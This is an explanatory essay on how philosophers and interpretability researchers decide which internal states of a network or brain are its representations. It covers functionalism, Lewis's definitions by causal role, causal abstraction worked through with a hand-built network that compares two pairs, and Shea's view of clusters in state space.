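# How to Tell Which Internal States of a Changing Network Are Its Representations

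## Vehicles, contents and the question of which states represent

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something, such as a predator or the way home, and helps guide what the system does. Cognitive psychology, neuroscience and much of the philosophy of mind explain behaviour in terms of representations. Anyone who applies such an explanation to a particular system has to say which of its physical states are representations.

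In a conventional computer program, it is easy to tell which states are representations. A program that adds tax to a price keeps the price at one address in memory and the instructions for the sum at others, so a programmer can find the price and change it without changing the instructions. An artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, has no parts labelled as data or instructions, and neither does a brain. Both keep changing while they work, and several ways of grouping their physical states may fit the same account of what they do.

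### A network with eight units

*The Appeal of PDP* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) drew this contrast for models of memory. In most models of the time, a memory was a static copy of a pattern, and remembering meant finding the copy and moving it into a working store. A parallel distributed processing (PDP) model, in which many connected units work at once, instead keeps only connection strengths, which allow the network to re-create the pattern when something prompts it.

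One of their examples has four units for the look of an object and four for its smell. Each unit has an *activation*, its current level of activity, which can be positive or negative. Each connection has a *weight*, its strength. A smell unit multiplies the activation of each sight unit by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. Suppose that the look of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). If each of the sixteen weights is a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects, the look of the rose produces exactly its smell. A simple learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, can set these weights by changing each one a little whenever the look and smell occur together, in proportion to that same product.

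Each point in the network's *state space* is one possible combination of activations. The four smell units have a four-dimensional state space, and the smell of a rose is one point in it. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value so that one can observe the effect. Setting one sight unit to 0 while the rose is in view reduces the strength of every smell unit from 1 to 0.75 without changing its sign, whereas setting one weight to 0 instead reduces only one smell unit to 0.75.

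The weights seem to be the best candidates for where this network stores its knowledge of how roses smell, since they persist when no rose is present. But the weights also carry out the processing that maps a rose's appearance to its smell. McClelland and colleagues accepted that using knowledge is therefore "part and parcel of the processing itself". Data and process are thus already hard to separate in a network of eight units with fixed weights, and in a brain the weights also keep changing.

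### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical state, pattern or process that carries the content, and the content is what the vehicle represents. When someone writes "the cat is asleep", the ink marks are the vehicle, and the content is that the cat is asleep.

People who work on networks often fail to distinguish vehicles from contents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports this confusion in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal mechanisms. Its researchers sometimes use the word "feature" for a neuron or a direction in state space, which are possible vehicles, and sometimes for a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge, which are contents. Studying what a network has learned to represent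 is a different line of research from studying which of its internal states represent it.

The confusion matters because vehicles need not resemble their contents. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against inferring the properties of one from those of the other. A thought can have parts that recombine, as the parts of a sentence do, but its vehicle may or may not have matching parts. The same content can also have different vehicles. Someone who reasons about a triangle on the page may use a different vehicle from someone who reasons about the same triangle in imagination. Hurley also allowed that a relation between events scattered across a network could be a vehicle, even if no single cell tracks that relation. This considerably enlarges the search for vehicles, because a network has far more relations among its parts than it has parts.

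*Individuating* vehicles means saying what makes something one vehicle rather than two, and this vehicle rather than another. Content alone can't settle this. Drayson, in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, uses the case of Lois Lane, who has one concept of Superman and another of Clark Kent. Both concepts refer to the same man but lead her to act differently, so there must be two vehicles. Fine physical detail can't settle it either, because two neural states can differ in many ways and still be instances of the same vehicle, much as "cat" and "CAT" are the same word to a reader. On this view, vehicles are individuated by the properties to which the system's own mechanisms are sensitive. Those might be the shapes of symbols in a classical computer, clusters of points in the state space of a network, or *attractor basins*, regions from which a changing system settles into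 the same state.

### Functionalism and the demand for a unique answer

The question is most pressing for *functionalism*, the doctrine that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role. A state's *causal role* is its pattern of causes and effects, including those it would have in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning.

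The motive for functionalism is that very different materials could play the role of pain. In humans, a certain kind of neural activity may play it. In a silicon Martian or an android, something else would, and a functionalist can say that all three are in pain. The rival identity theory equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, so it seems to imply that a creature whose brain is unlike ours cannot be in pain, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

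Functionalists treat the material as irrelevant, so they cannot appeal to it when two groupings of physical states play the same role. They let the states that play the roles vary between species, and even between people, but they require the functional definitions to pick out one set of states within each individual. This condition plausibly holds for the tax program, but there is reason to doubt that it holds for networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), trained networks often match a simple algorithm only after someone has re-described their activations, for instance by rotating the axes of state space. The vehicle is then something more abstract than the activity of any one unit. If some re-descriptions are legitimate, a functionalist has to explain which ones are not.

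### Three questions, and a frog

Philosophers ask at least three questions about representation. The *status question* is whether a system, or a state of it, represents at all. The *content question*, which most of the literature is about, is what a given state represents. The *vehicle question*, the subject here, is which states do the representing.

Its usual example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959, reprinted 1968), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues reported finding cells in the frog's optic nerve that they were tempted to call bug perceivers. According to NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, these cells did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of the frog's habitat in front of its eye, but did respond to a fly-sized object moved by a magnet. A frog will jump at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, and will starve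 when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

Whether the cells represent flies, frog food, or small dark moving things determines what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a frog that snaps at a moving pellet has misrepresented it if the content is *fly*, but not if the content is *small, dark, moving thing*. An appeal to evolution does not immediately settle which content is correct, because natural selection favoured the frog's detector both for responding to small dark moving things and for getting the frog fed. Some philosophers reply that the frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutritional value, so nutrition cannot be part of the visual content. Others, including David Papineau, accept that the content may be indeterminate for so simple a creature.

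Everyone in this dispute talks as if the vehicle had already been identified. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace starts from the same frog and asks what the vehicle is. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes. The vehicle could be a single spike, a sequence of spikes, or the rate of firing compared with a baseline. It could also be a population of neurons, in which case the relevant property might be their arrangement, their connections with one another, or the places to which they project. Mace distinguishes two difficulties. The first is that there is no agreed way to choose among these candidates. The second is that each candidate has unclear boundaries, such as how many neurons belong to the population and above what rate firing counts. In practice, researchers set these boundaries by convention, by the resolution of their instruments, or by stipulation. Answering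 the content question would resolve neither difficulty.

### Why carrying information is not enough

The proposal that the vehicles are whichever states carry information about the world is far too broad for someone who wants to know what is special about brains. A state carries information about something when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing one helps in guessing the other. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Causes and effects would also represent each other, so green leaves would represent past sunlight.

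Correlation doesn't give a good account of error either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs usually set off, then that state correlates with dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and correlation gives no reason to call the response to the horse a mistake. They add a worry specific to large networks, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of spurious correlations between activations and outside properties grows as models get bigger. They list individuating the vehicles as the first task remaining for work on such models.

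Baker, Lange and colleagues, who are philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, do not all agree on what a representation is, but in *Use and usability* (2026) they separate four properties that one might require of it. A state may *carry information*. The information may be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, is useful to a rat that is thinking of climbing out but not to one that is looking for the exit. The information may be in a *usable format*, one that the rest of the system could read. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but later stages of the visual system have to rework it before a simple decoder could extract it. Finally, the state may be *actually used*, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour, which it might not do even if it has the first three properties.

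From these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels, each a way in which researchers use the word "representation":

- At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information.
- At Level 2, it is a state whose information is useful or in a usable format, so that the system could exploit it. The standard test is to train a simple decoder on recorded activity and see whether it can recover, say, whether the animal was looking at a face.
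- At Level 3, it is a state that the system does use, and to show this one normally has to intervene. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about motion. The case that area MT, a region of visual cortex, represents the direction rests partly on experiments in which interventions on MT changed the monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues argue that each level serves a different kind of research, and they reject a ranking with the real representations at the top. The later levels do not simply contain the earlier ones. A traveller who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has a stored pattern that as yet does almost nothing, so it does not qualify as a representation at Level 3, but anyone who studies how the traveller later learns the language will need to count it. In an informal poll they held at a conference in 2024, some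 researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it lower.

The levels give only limited help with the vehicle question. Level 1 admits practically every function of the input as a candidate. At Level 2, the answer depends on which decoder the investigator assumes the system has. Level 3 makes real progress by excluding states that have no effects, but interventions on brains often affect whole regions at once. An experiment can show that activity in a region matters to a decision without showing whether the rate or the timing of the spikes carried the content. In the frog, for example, biologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, mediates prey capture, but they still dispute both the format and the content of the representation there.

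### Hard to find, or not there to find

This difficulty may arise because each system has a definite set of vehicles that investigators cannot yet identify, or because several groupings of states are equally good and no further fact favours one. *Vehicle realism* is the view that there are facts, independent of investigators, about which states are vehicles. It is compatible with the first explanation but not the second.

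Frances Egan is a realist of this kind, but only about vehicles. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) she argues that content is partly a gloss that scientists add for their own purposes, while the vehicles are real structures in the brain. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that realism about vehicles can be combined with pragmatism about content. They write that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged". An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with some stimulus or behaviour, provisionally treats it as a representation of that thing, and then revises the supposed vehicle and content together, perhaps moving from single cells to whole populations. If identifying the vehicle relies this heavily on guesses about content, and content depends on the scientist's interests, then the vehicle seems to depend on those interests too. They suspect that pragmatism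 about both may be the better position.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that finding vehicles is a considerable achievement and that guesses about content help. A researcher may start with the idea that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, use it to find the structures involved, and later correct it. The guess's role in the discovery does not make it part of what was discovered. This seems right, because how people find a thing is poor evidence about whether it was there beforehand. But the argument does not show that a search starting from a different guess would have ended at the same structures, which is what a realist needs.

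The arguments against vehicle realism also prove less than they may seem to. Mace's paper concludes that current neuroscience does not establish vehicle realism, because researchers recognise "the same" pattern in two brains only after smoothing and averaging away the differences. That leaves realism unproven but does not show that it is false. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts, pointing to a method that extracts more or fewer features depending on settings the experimenter chooses. Yet a coarse and a fine description can both be accurate, as descriptions of an organ and of its cells are. The problem for realism would be rival groupings at the same level of detail that conflict over which states carry a given content.

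Researchers can partly test whether such rival groupings survive. If ignorance is the only obstacle to choosing among them, better recordings and more precise interventions should keep shrinking the list of candidates until one is left. If there is no fact about which is correct, several would remain even after someone had measured every unit and tried every intervention. Nobody is close to doing that with a brain. In an artificial network, researchers can read and set every activation and weight, so poor instruments cannot explain any rival groupings that persist there.

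## The view that causal role identifies a representation

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so for them the vehicles are whichever physical states fill the roles that psychology describes. To find the vehicle of someone's belief that it is raining, a functionalist would look for the state that rain on the window tends to produce and that tends to lead the person to pick up an umbrella if they want to stay dry.

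### Why causal role looks like the right criterion

Psychologists posit representations to explain behaviour, and their explanations seem to be causal. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been otherwise. A person's belief about rain explains why they took an umbrella, because they would have left it at home without the belief. A state that made no such difference could not explain the behaviour, however well it correlated with the weather.

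In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a related account, in which we explain a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how they work together. The function of a part is whatever it contributes to the capacity. A heart both pumps and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain circulation. A neural state also has many effects, and on this approach only those that contribute to the capacity being studied, such as finding the way home, are relevant to what the state represents.

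Different materials can also share a role, which was the original motive for functionalism. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis allowed that even the jangling of a huge collection of beer cans might occupy a mental role. Drayson argues in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* that grouping neural states within one brain by role lets a psychologist state generalisations that a purely neural description would miss.

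Another argument concerns a system's intermediate states. Inputs and outputs are connected to the world fairly plainly, through the senses and through action. The states between them have no such direct connection, so they seem to get their meaning from their place in the system. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 that a vehicle's content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, promoted conceptual role semantics, an approach to meaning designed for cognitive science. It ties what a representation means to its role in a thinker's mental life, and in its strongest versions, the meaning is nothing more than that role.

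David Chalmers applied the idea to computation in the 1990s. Earlier philosophers had said that a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states in a way that preserves the transitions between them. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Chalmers proposed a stricter condition, in which a program's state is a list of separate values and the system must have parts corresponding to those values, with causal relations among the parts that match the program's rules.

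Causal roles also help in counting vehicles. Drayson discusses Robert Rupert's 2011 argument that the number of active vehicles in a brain helps to explain behaviour. When the brain sends a command to move a hand, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the result, which lets it correct errors before feedback arrives. The command and the copy plausibly count as two vehicles, since one moves the hand and the other feeds a simulation. Rupert's example of face perception is less convincing. An area of the cortex that responds to faces is more active when people consciously see a face than when a coloured image shown to the other eye cancels it out. Rupert took the extra activity to be extra representations. Drayson replies that the individual neural events would count as separate representations only if some process treated them differently, and that Rupert gives no reason to think there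 is such a process.

A state's causal role may not fully determine its content. In a well-known thought experiment, Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The same type of state leads both of them to drink, but many philosophers hold that it refers to a different liquid in each. One can therefore accept that causal roles inside the head identify which states carry content and still hold that the content depends partly on things outside the head.

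A description of behaviour can also be useful without picking out a vehicle. Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description helped in playing against the program, although no state in the program had that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives Jerry Fodor's answer that a system can conform to a rule without representing it. The chess program represents positions on the board, and its tendency to move the queen early comes from how it processes them. Someone who identifies vehicles by role therefore has to look for states that take part in the processing, and cannot assume that there is one for every belief that helps predict behaviour.

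### Lewis's definition of mental terms

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, defined mental states by their roles, and defined them all at once to avoid what seems to be a circle. Pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it, and a desire leads to different actions depending on what the person believes, so it is hard to define any of these states before the others.

He illustrated the method with a detective who explains a murder to the people gathered in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X was once Body's business partner, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand every other word. Suppose they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people.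 They then have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, and they can work out who Y is without first knowing who X is.

The general method starts by writing a theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], in which t₁ to tₙ are the new terms and everyone already understands the remaining words. Replacing the new terms with variables gives T[x₁, …, xₙ]. Any sequence of things that makes this formula true is a *realisation* of the theory. The claim that there is at least one realisation is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis's definition requires exactly one:

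(t₁, …, tₙ) = the only sequence (x₁, …, xₙ) such that T[x₁, …, xₙ]

Each new term names the thing in its own place in that sequence.

For the mind, T consists of platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. They state how people in certain mental states tend to behave in response to certain stimuli, and which further mental states they tend to enter. A few platitudes may be false, so Lewis asked only that the states satisfy most of them. T's new terms name mental states, and its old terms describe stimuli, behaviour and causes. In *Reduction of Mind*, he came to see T as tacit knowledge, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which people can apply without being able to list its principles.

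If pain is by definition the occupant of a certain role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, then pain is that neural state. Lewis emphasised that this conclusion follows logically from the two premises, so we don't need to assume it for the sake of a simpler science. If the method works, it also answers the vehicle question, at least for the states that common-sense psychology names.

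### What happens when two sets of states fit

The word "only" in the definition is essential. Suppose the detective's story were true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Lewis held in 1972 that X, Y and Z would then name nobody, since "there is no such thing as the occupant of a doubly occupied role". Even Y would name nobody, although Peacock has that role in both trios, because the definition makes Y the second member of the only trio that fits the story, and two trios fit. Two ways of grouping a network's states might likewise yield the same vehicle for one belief and different vehicles for the rest, and on this definition even that belief would have no vehicle.

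In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis explained why he accepted such a strict condition. If several sets of things fit a theory, its terms either name nothing or name the members of an arbitrarily chosen set. He thought both options concede too much to those who regard theories as mere devices for calculation. He argued that scientists can reasonably hope a good theory does not have two realisations, and that he knew of no good reason for them to settle for less, but he did not argue that a second realisation is impossible.

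Lewis also described a trade-off that recurs in this debate. A stronger theory puts more conditions on its realisations, which makes it less likely that two sets of things will satisfy it but more likely that none will. To reduce the second risk, he allowed for near misses. If the detective was wrong about when Y went up to the attic, the names still refer to the three people the story comes closest to describing. But there must be a single best fit, and it must be close enough, so two equally good fits would cause the same problem as before.

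Lewis later relaxed his view of double occupancy. In *Reduction of Mind* he suggested that it might be better to call a doubly occupied term ambiguous than to say it names nothing, much as "the moon of Mars" could refer to either of two moons. This would preserve many ordinary explanations. If every candidate for the belief about rain would have made the person take the umbrella, it hardly matters which one the word "belief" refers to. But this approach would still leave open which candidate is the vehicle.

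Lewis restricted his identifications to kinds, such as humans or Martians, so differences between creatures were not a problem for him. He also warned against finding differences where a broader description would remove them. Two calculators of the same design might store the carried digit in different registers, A or B, depending on the position of a switch. In both machines the digit is in the register that the switch selects, so we should not conclude that they carry digits by means of different states.

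In the same way, some apparent rivals in a network might turn out to be a single vehicle. But this reply does not work when two groupings cut across each other in one network at one time and assign a given content to states that do not go together under any natural description. Lewis hoped for unique realisation but never tried to prove it, and the arguments that many groupings can fit a single role challenge that hope.

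### Total role and partial role

A state has many causes and effects, so anyone who identifies it by its causal role has to decide which of them count. Lewis counted only those that are common knowledge. This principle works for pain and belief, but not for states that only a scientist would posit, since there is no common knowledge about them.

Susan Schneider met this problem in her work on the *language of thought*, the hypothesis that we think by manipulating symbols in an inner language distinct from any natural language. Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, observe that its supporters had never settled what makes two mental symbols instances of the same type. What the symbols refer to can't settle it, because a person can have different symbols for Superman and Clark Kent, who are the same man. Schneider gave another reason in an exchange with the philosopher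 Gualtiero Piccinini. Supporters hope to explain meaning as a relation between a symbol and something in the world, which would be circular if they needed the meaning to identify the symbol.

Schneider therefore sorts symbols by their roles in the algorithms of the *central system*, the part of the mind that combines information from different senses and produces complex thought. She uses Lewis's technique, but replaces the platitudes with the laws of a completed cognitive science. A symbol's role is its *total* computational role because it includes every law in which the symbol figures.

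She has three arguments for sorting symbols this way. The first is that classical computation, on which the language of thought is modelled, already requires it. Programmers would see little sense in calling two symbols the same type if they did different things in the program. The second is that cognitive processing would not be symbolic at all if symbols were typed in some other way.

In her third argument, she explains why the role has to be total. Suppose two symbols behave alike under nine laws but differently under a tenth. If psychologists treat them as the same symbol, they must either accept exceptions to the tenth law or drop it and leave some of the thinker's behaviour unexplained.

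If a symbol is identified by its total causal role, people may never share one. Someone who knows that dogs can't safely eat grapes will draw conclusions about dogs that someone who doesn't know this won't, so their symbols for dogs have different total roles. Learning this fact would even replace a person's symbol for dogs with a new one. If no two people have the same symbols, it is unclear how psychologists could state laws about symbols that apply to more than one person.

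Piccinini's *On Individuating LOT Symbols* comments on a draft in which Schneider answered this objection. She answered partly that cognitive science also has laws about contents, and people can share contents without sharing symbols. For example, psychologists can describe the moon illusion, in which the moon looks larger near the horizon, for everybody at once, and then explain it in detail by breaking the capacity down into simpler processes. She added that she had deliberately assumed the worst case, and left open the possibility that only a symbol's relations to other symbols matter, or only its role in some part of the central system, such as long-term memory.

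Piccinini proposed identifying a symbol by a partial role, its *primitive* computational role, which is how it affects a system's components and their basic operations. Two people whose minds have the same basic architecture could then share symbols despite knowing different facts. Researchers could also discover such a role one component at a time. He doubted that they could ever be sure of having found a total role, because it seems to involve every possible input and internal state. Schneider thought this doubt was no worse than the usual uncertainty about whether scientists have run enough tests to discover a law. She objected instead that nobody can say what the primitive roles are in a brain. She had searched neuroscience for a way to individuate states of the central system and had found nothing clear.

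Schneider's reply does allow psychology to make generalisations. However, on her view people share contents but not vehicles, so it gives up on *re-identification*, recognising the same type of vehicle at another time or in another system. Total role causes fewer problems when the question is which states are the vehicles in one network at one moment, because this requires no comparison with another mind. For that question, total role has the same advantage as Lewis's stronger theories, since each extra cause or effect may rule out a rival grouping.

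If only part of a symbol's causal role identifies it, symbols are easy to share, but the view needs a principle for choosing that part. The choice is fairly natural for a logical symbol such as "and", because a thinker uses it to go from two separate thoughts to their combination and back. With a symbol for dogs, no small set of inferences stands out. Two symbols could instead count as the same if their roles are similar enough, but this requires a principle for how similar they have to be.

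### Information, use and error

Much research on networks settles the matter by concentrating on one task. The relevant part of a state's role is then its contribution to that task. Jacqueline Harding (2023) summarised what it takes, in the context of a task, for a vehicle R to represent a property P:

- **Information**: R carries information about P.
- **Use**: the system uses that information to perform the task.
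- **Misrepresentation**: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

The conditions on information and use resemble the levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. The third condition adds the possibility of error, which correlation alone does not explain.

The conditions test a state that somebody has already picked out, but they don't specify how to divide a system into candidate states. For that, Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction.

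### Causal abstraction

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that either sets it to a fixed value or computes its value from other variables. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the rules until every variable has a value. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces one or more rules with constants.

Take a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm that a psychologist proposes. Relating them requires two translations. The function τ turns a complete assignment of values in L into one in H, and the function ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write Run(L, i) for the values that L's variables take when one runs it under intervention i. The translations are faithful if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

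τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

If we intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result, we must get the same result as if we had translated the intervention and run the simple model. The two models then agree about what happens and about what would happen under each of those interventions. This condition is a precise version of Chalmers's demand that the causal relations match.

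The definition so far permits some strange translations. A *constructive abstraction* restricts them by assigning each variable in H a separate set of variables in L, with no overlap between sets, and a function that computes the H variable's value from the values in its set. Some variables in L may belong to no set. The values in each set are candidates for the vehicle of whatever the corresponding H variable represents.

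Geiger, Harding and Icard's full definition of implementation is slightly more permissive. One may first re-describe L's variables using a reversible function, such as a rotation of the axes of state space, and then look for a constructive abstraction of the result. The definition does not specify which re-descriptions are allowed. It requires only that a suitable one exist, just as a Ramsey sentence requires only that a theory have some realisation. It omits Lewis's further condition that there be only one.

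### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "alike" if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown success.

A simple algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ does the same for the faces. The answer, C, is 1 ("alike") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

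The network has four inputs, x₁ and x₂ for the shapes and x₃ and x₄ for the faces. Let 1 stand for a circle or a smile, and 0 for a diamond or a frown. Every later unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. The first hidden layer, meaning the first layer of units between input and output, computes differences:

- unit 1: x₁ − x₂
- unit 2: x₂ − x₁
- unit 3: x₃ − x₄
- unit 4: x₄ − x₃

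The next layer combines them, with u₁ standing for the activation of unit 1, and so on:

- unit 5: u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄
- unit 6: u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂
- unit 7: u₁ + u₂
- unit 8: u₃ + u₄

The output unit computes u₅ + u₆ − 0.99u₇ − 0.99u₈. An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike". Three inputs show how it works:

| Shapes | Faces | Units 1–4 | Units 5–8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
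| 1, 1 (same) | 0, 0 (same) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0: alike |
| 1, 0 (different) | 0, 1 (different) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0: alike (the total is −1.98) |
| 1, 0 (different) | 1, 1 (same) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01: not alike |

Units 3 and 4 together are the vehicle for "the two faces are the same". The faces match exactly when the two units have equal activations. Neither unit is enough alone. Unit 3, for example, is at 0 both when the faces match and when a frown is followed by a smile. In the same way, units 1 and 2 together correspond to B₁.

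An intervention confirms the match. In the last row's input, the shapes differ and the faces are the same. Setting unit 4 to 1 for this input puts units 3 and 4 in the state that unlike faces would have produced, and the output changes to "alike". In the algorithm, B₁ is 0 for this input, and setting B₂ to 0 as well changes C to 1, which also means "alike". The intervention also meets Harding's condition on misrepresentation, because units 3 and 4 represent the faces as different when they are the same, and this makes the answer wrong.

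Unit 8's activation is 0 exactly when the faces match, so this single unit carries the same information as units 3 and 4. Setting it to 1 in the last row also changes the answer to "alike", just as B₂ would. In the top row, where both pairs match, setting unit 8 to 1 lowers the output unit's total to −0.99, so the answer stays at "alike", whereas setting B₂ to 0 in the algorithm gives "not alike". Setting unit 4 to 1 in the top row gives "not alike", with an output of 0.01. A decoder trained on recorded activity would therefore work as well with unit 8 as with units 3 and 4, and even a single intervention might seem to confirm that unit 8 is the representation. But only units 3 and 4 have the effects that B₂ should have in every case. This is a success for causal role, since it distinguishes two states that information alone could not.

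Geiger, Harding and Icard designed this network by hand to fit the algorithm exactly. Real networks usually fit less well, which makes error harder to define. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except on one pair of unlike faces, which puts it into the state it normally has for matching faces. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents those faces, but we could also write a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, and the network would implement that algorithm without error.

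To call the response a mistake, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less accurately. One reason to prefer it could be that some larger process tends to correct the response as an error. Another is that simpler algorithms tend to predict better. The first reason is more useful to a realist about vehicles because it depends on what the system does, whereas simplicity may depend on how the investigator describes the system.

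We may also need to re-describe a trained network's activations before the network matches an algorithm. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task and looked for sets of hidden units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but found none. The algorithm did match once they rotated the axes of the space formed by a group of units in one layer, so that each new axis mixed the activations of many units. The state with the causal role of B₂ was a pattern across the layer.

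## The view that representations are regions or shapes in a network's state space

The state with a given causal role may be a pattern across a whole layer of a network, which is a single point in that layer's state space. But a network rarely returns to exactly the same point, even for two inputs that it treats alike. Some philosophers therefore look for vehicles in the geometry of state space, and have proposed groups of neighbouring points, the places where a changing network settles, and the arrangement of many points relative to one another.

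### Clusters of points

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urged philosophers to be explicit about what carries content in a connectionist system (an artificial neural network). He argued that the vehicles of content in a trained network are clusters of points in the state space of each hidden layer, a proposal he had already worked out in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003).

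Shea opposed the common assumption that each hidden unit represents some feature. Researchers try to identify the feature by looking for what the inputs that activate the unit have in common, and they often end up with a long list of alternatives that doesn't match any concept people use. The assumption is also too permissive. Even in an untrained network with random weights, some inputs will activate each unit, so the network would be full of representations.

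He set four requirements for a way of sorting a network's states into types of vehicle:

- It should ignore the details of particular activation patterns and weights.
- It should capture something in the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
- It should apply to other networks that have learned the same task.
- It should help to explain how the network responds correctly to new samples, which it did not meet in training.

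Exact activation patterns do not meet these requirements, because networks that learn the same task from different starting weights usually develop different patterns. A list of inputs and outputs would apply to all of those networks, but it leaves out the mechanism.

To find the clusters, a researcher fixes the weights after training, presents the training samples again and plots the point each one produces in the hidden layer. Shea leaves out the few samples the network still gets wrong. Points belong to the same cluster if they are close together compared with the spread of the whole set. Closeness matters because later units add up weighted activations, so nearby points give them similar totals.

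Take an invented network that sorts plants into poisonous and safe. It has two hidden units, and its output unit adds the activation of unit 1 to a fifth of the activation of unit 2. A total below 3 means "poisonous". Six training plants produce these patterns:

| Plant | Sap | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | milky | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| B | milky | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.42 |
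| C | milky | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| D | clear | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.20 |
| E | clear | 5.2 | 2.0 | 5.60 |
| F | clear | 5.1 | 2.1 | 5.52 |

All six patterns are different, but they form two clusters. Patterns in the same cluster are at most about 1.1 apart, and patterns in different clusters are at least 3.8 apart. On Shea's view, this layer has two types of vehicle, one shared by plants A, B and C and the other by plants D, E and F.

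Suppose a new plant, G, produces the pattern (1.3, 1.4). The network has never been in this state before, but the point lies close to A, B and C, and the output total is 1.58, so the network correctly classifies G as poisonous. Part of the explanation is that it treated G in the same way as A, B and C, but we also need to explain why this treatment gave the right answer for a new plant. Presumably G shares some property with those three plants that is relevant to being poisonous, such as milky sap, and the cluster tracks that property. Shea concludes that explaining success on new samples requires giving the cluster content. The cluster represents the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to what the outputs represent. The network can then make mistakes, since a plant with clear sap might land in the milky-sap cluster.

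When a network fails on new samples, we have no such reason to credit it with the content we expected. Shea retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network failed completely on a new batch. The original pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to distinguish morning light from afternoon light.

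Clusters in real networks can correspond to properties that the networks were not trained to output. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, was trained to output individual speech sounds, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. Jeffrey Elman's network for predicting the next word in a text developed nested clusters. It separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and, among the animate nouns, words for humans from words for other animals. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries and that a layer may have vehicles at several levels, but neither is a serious problem for vehicle realism.

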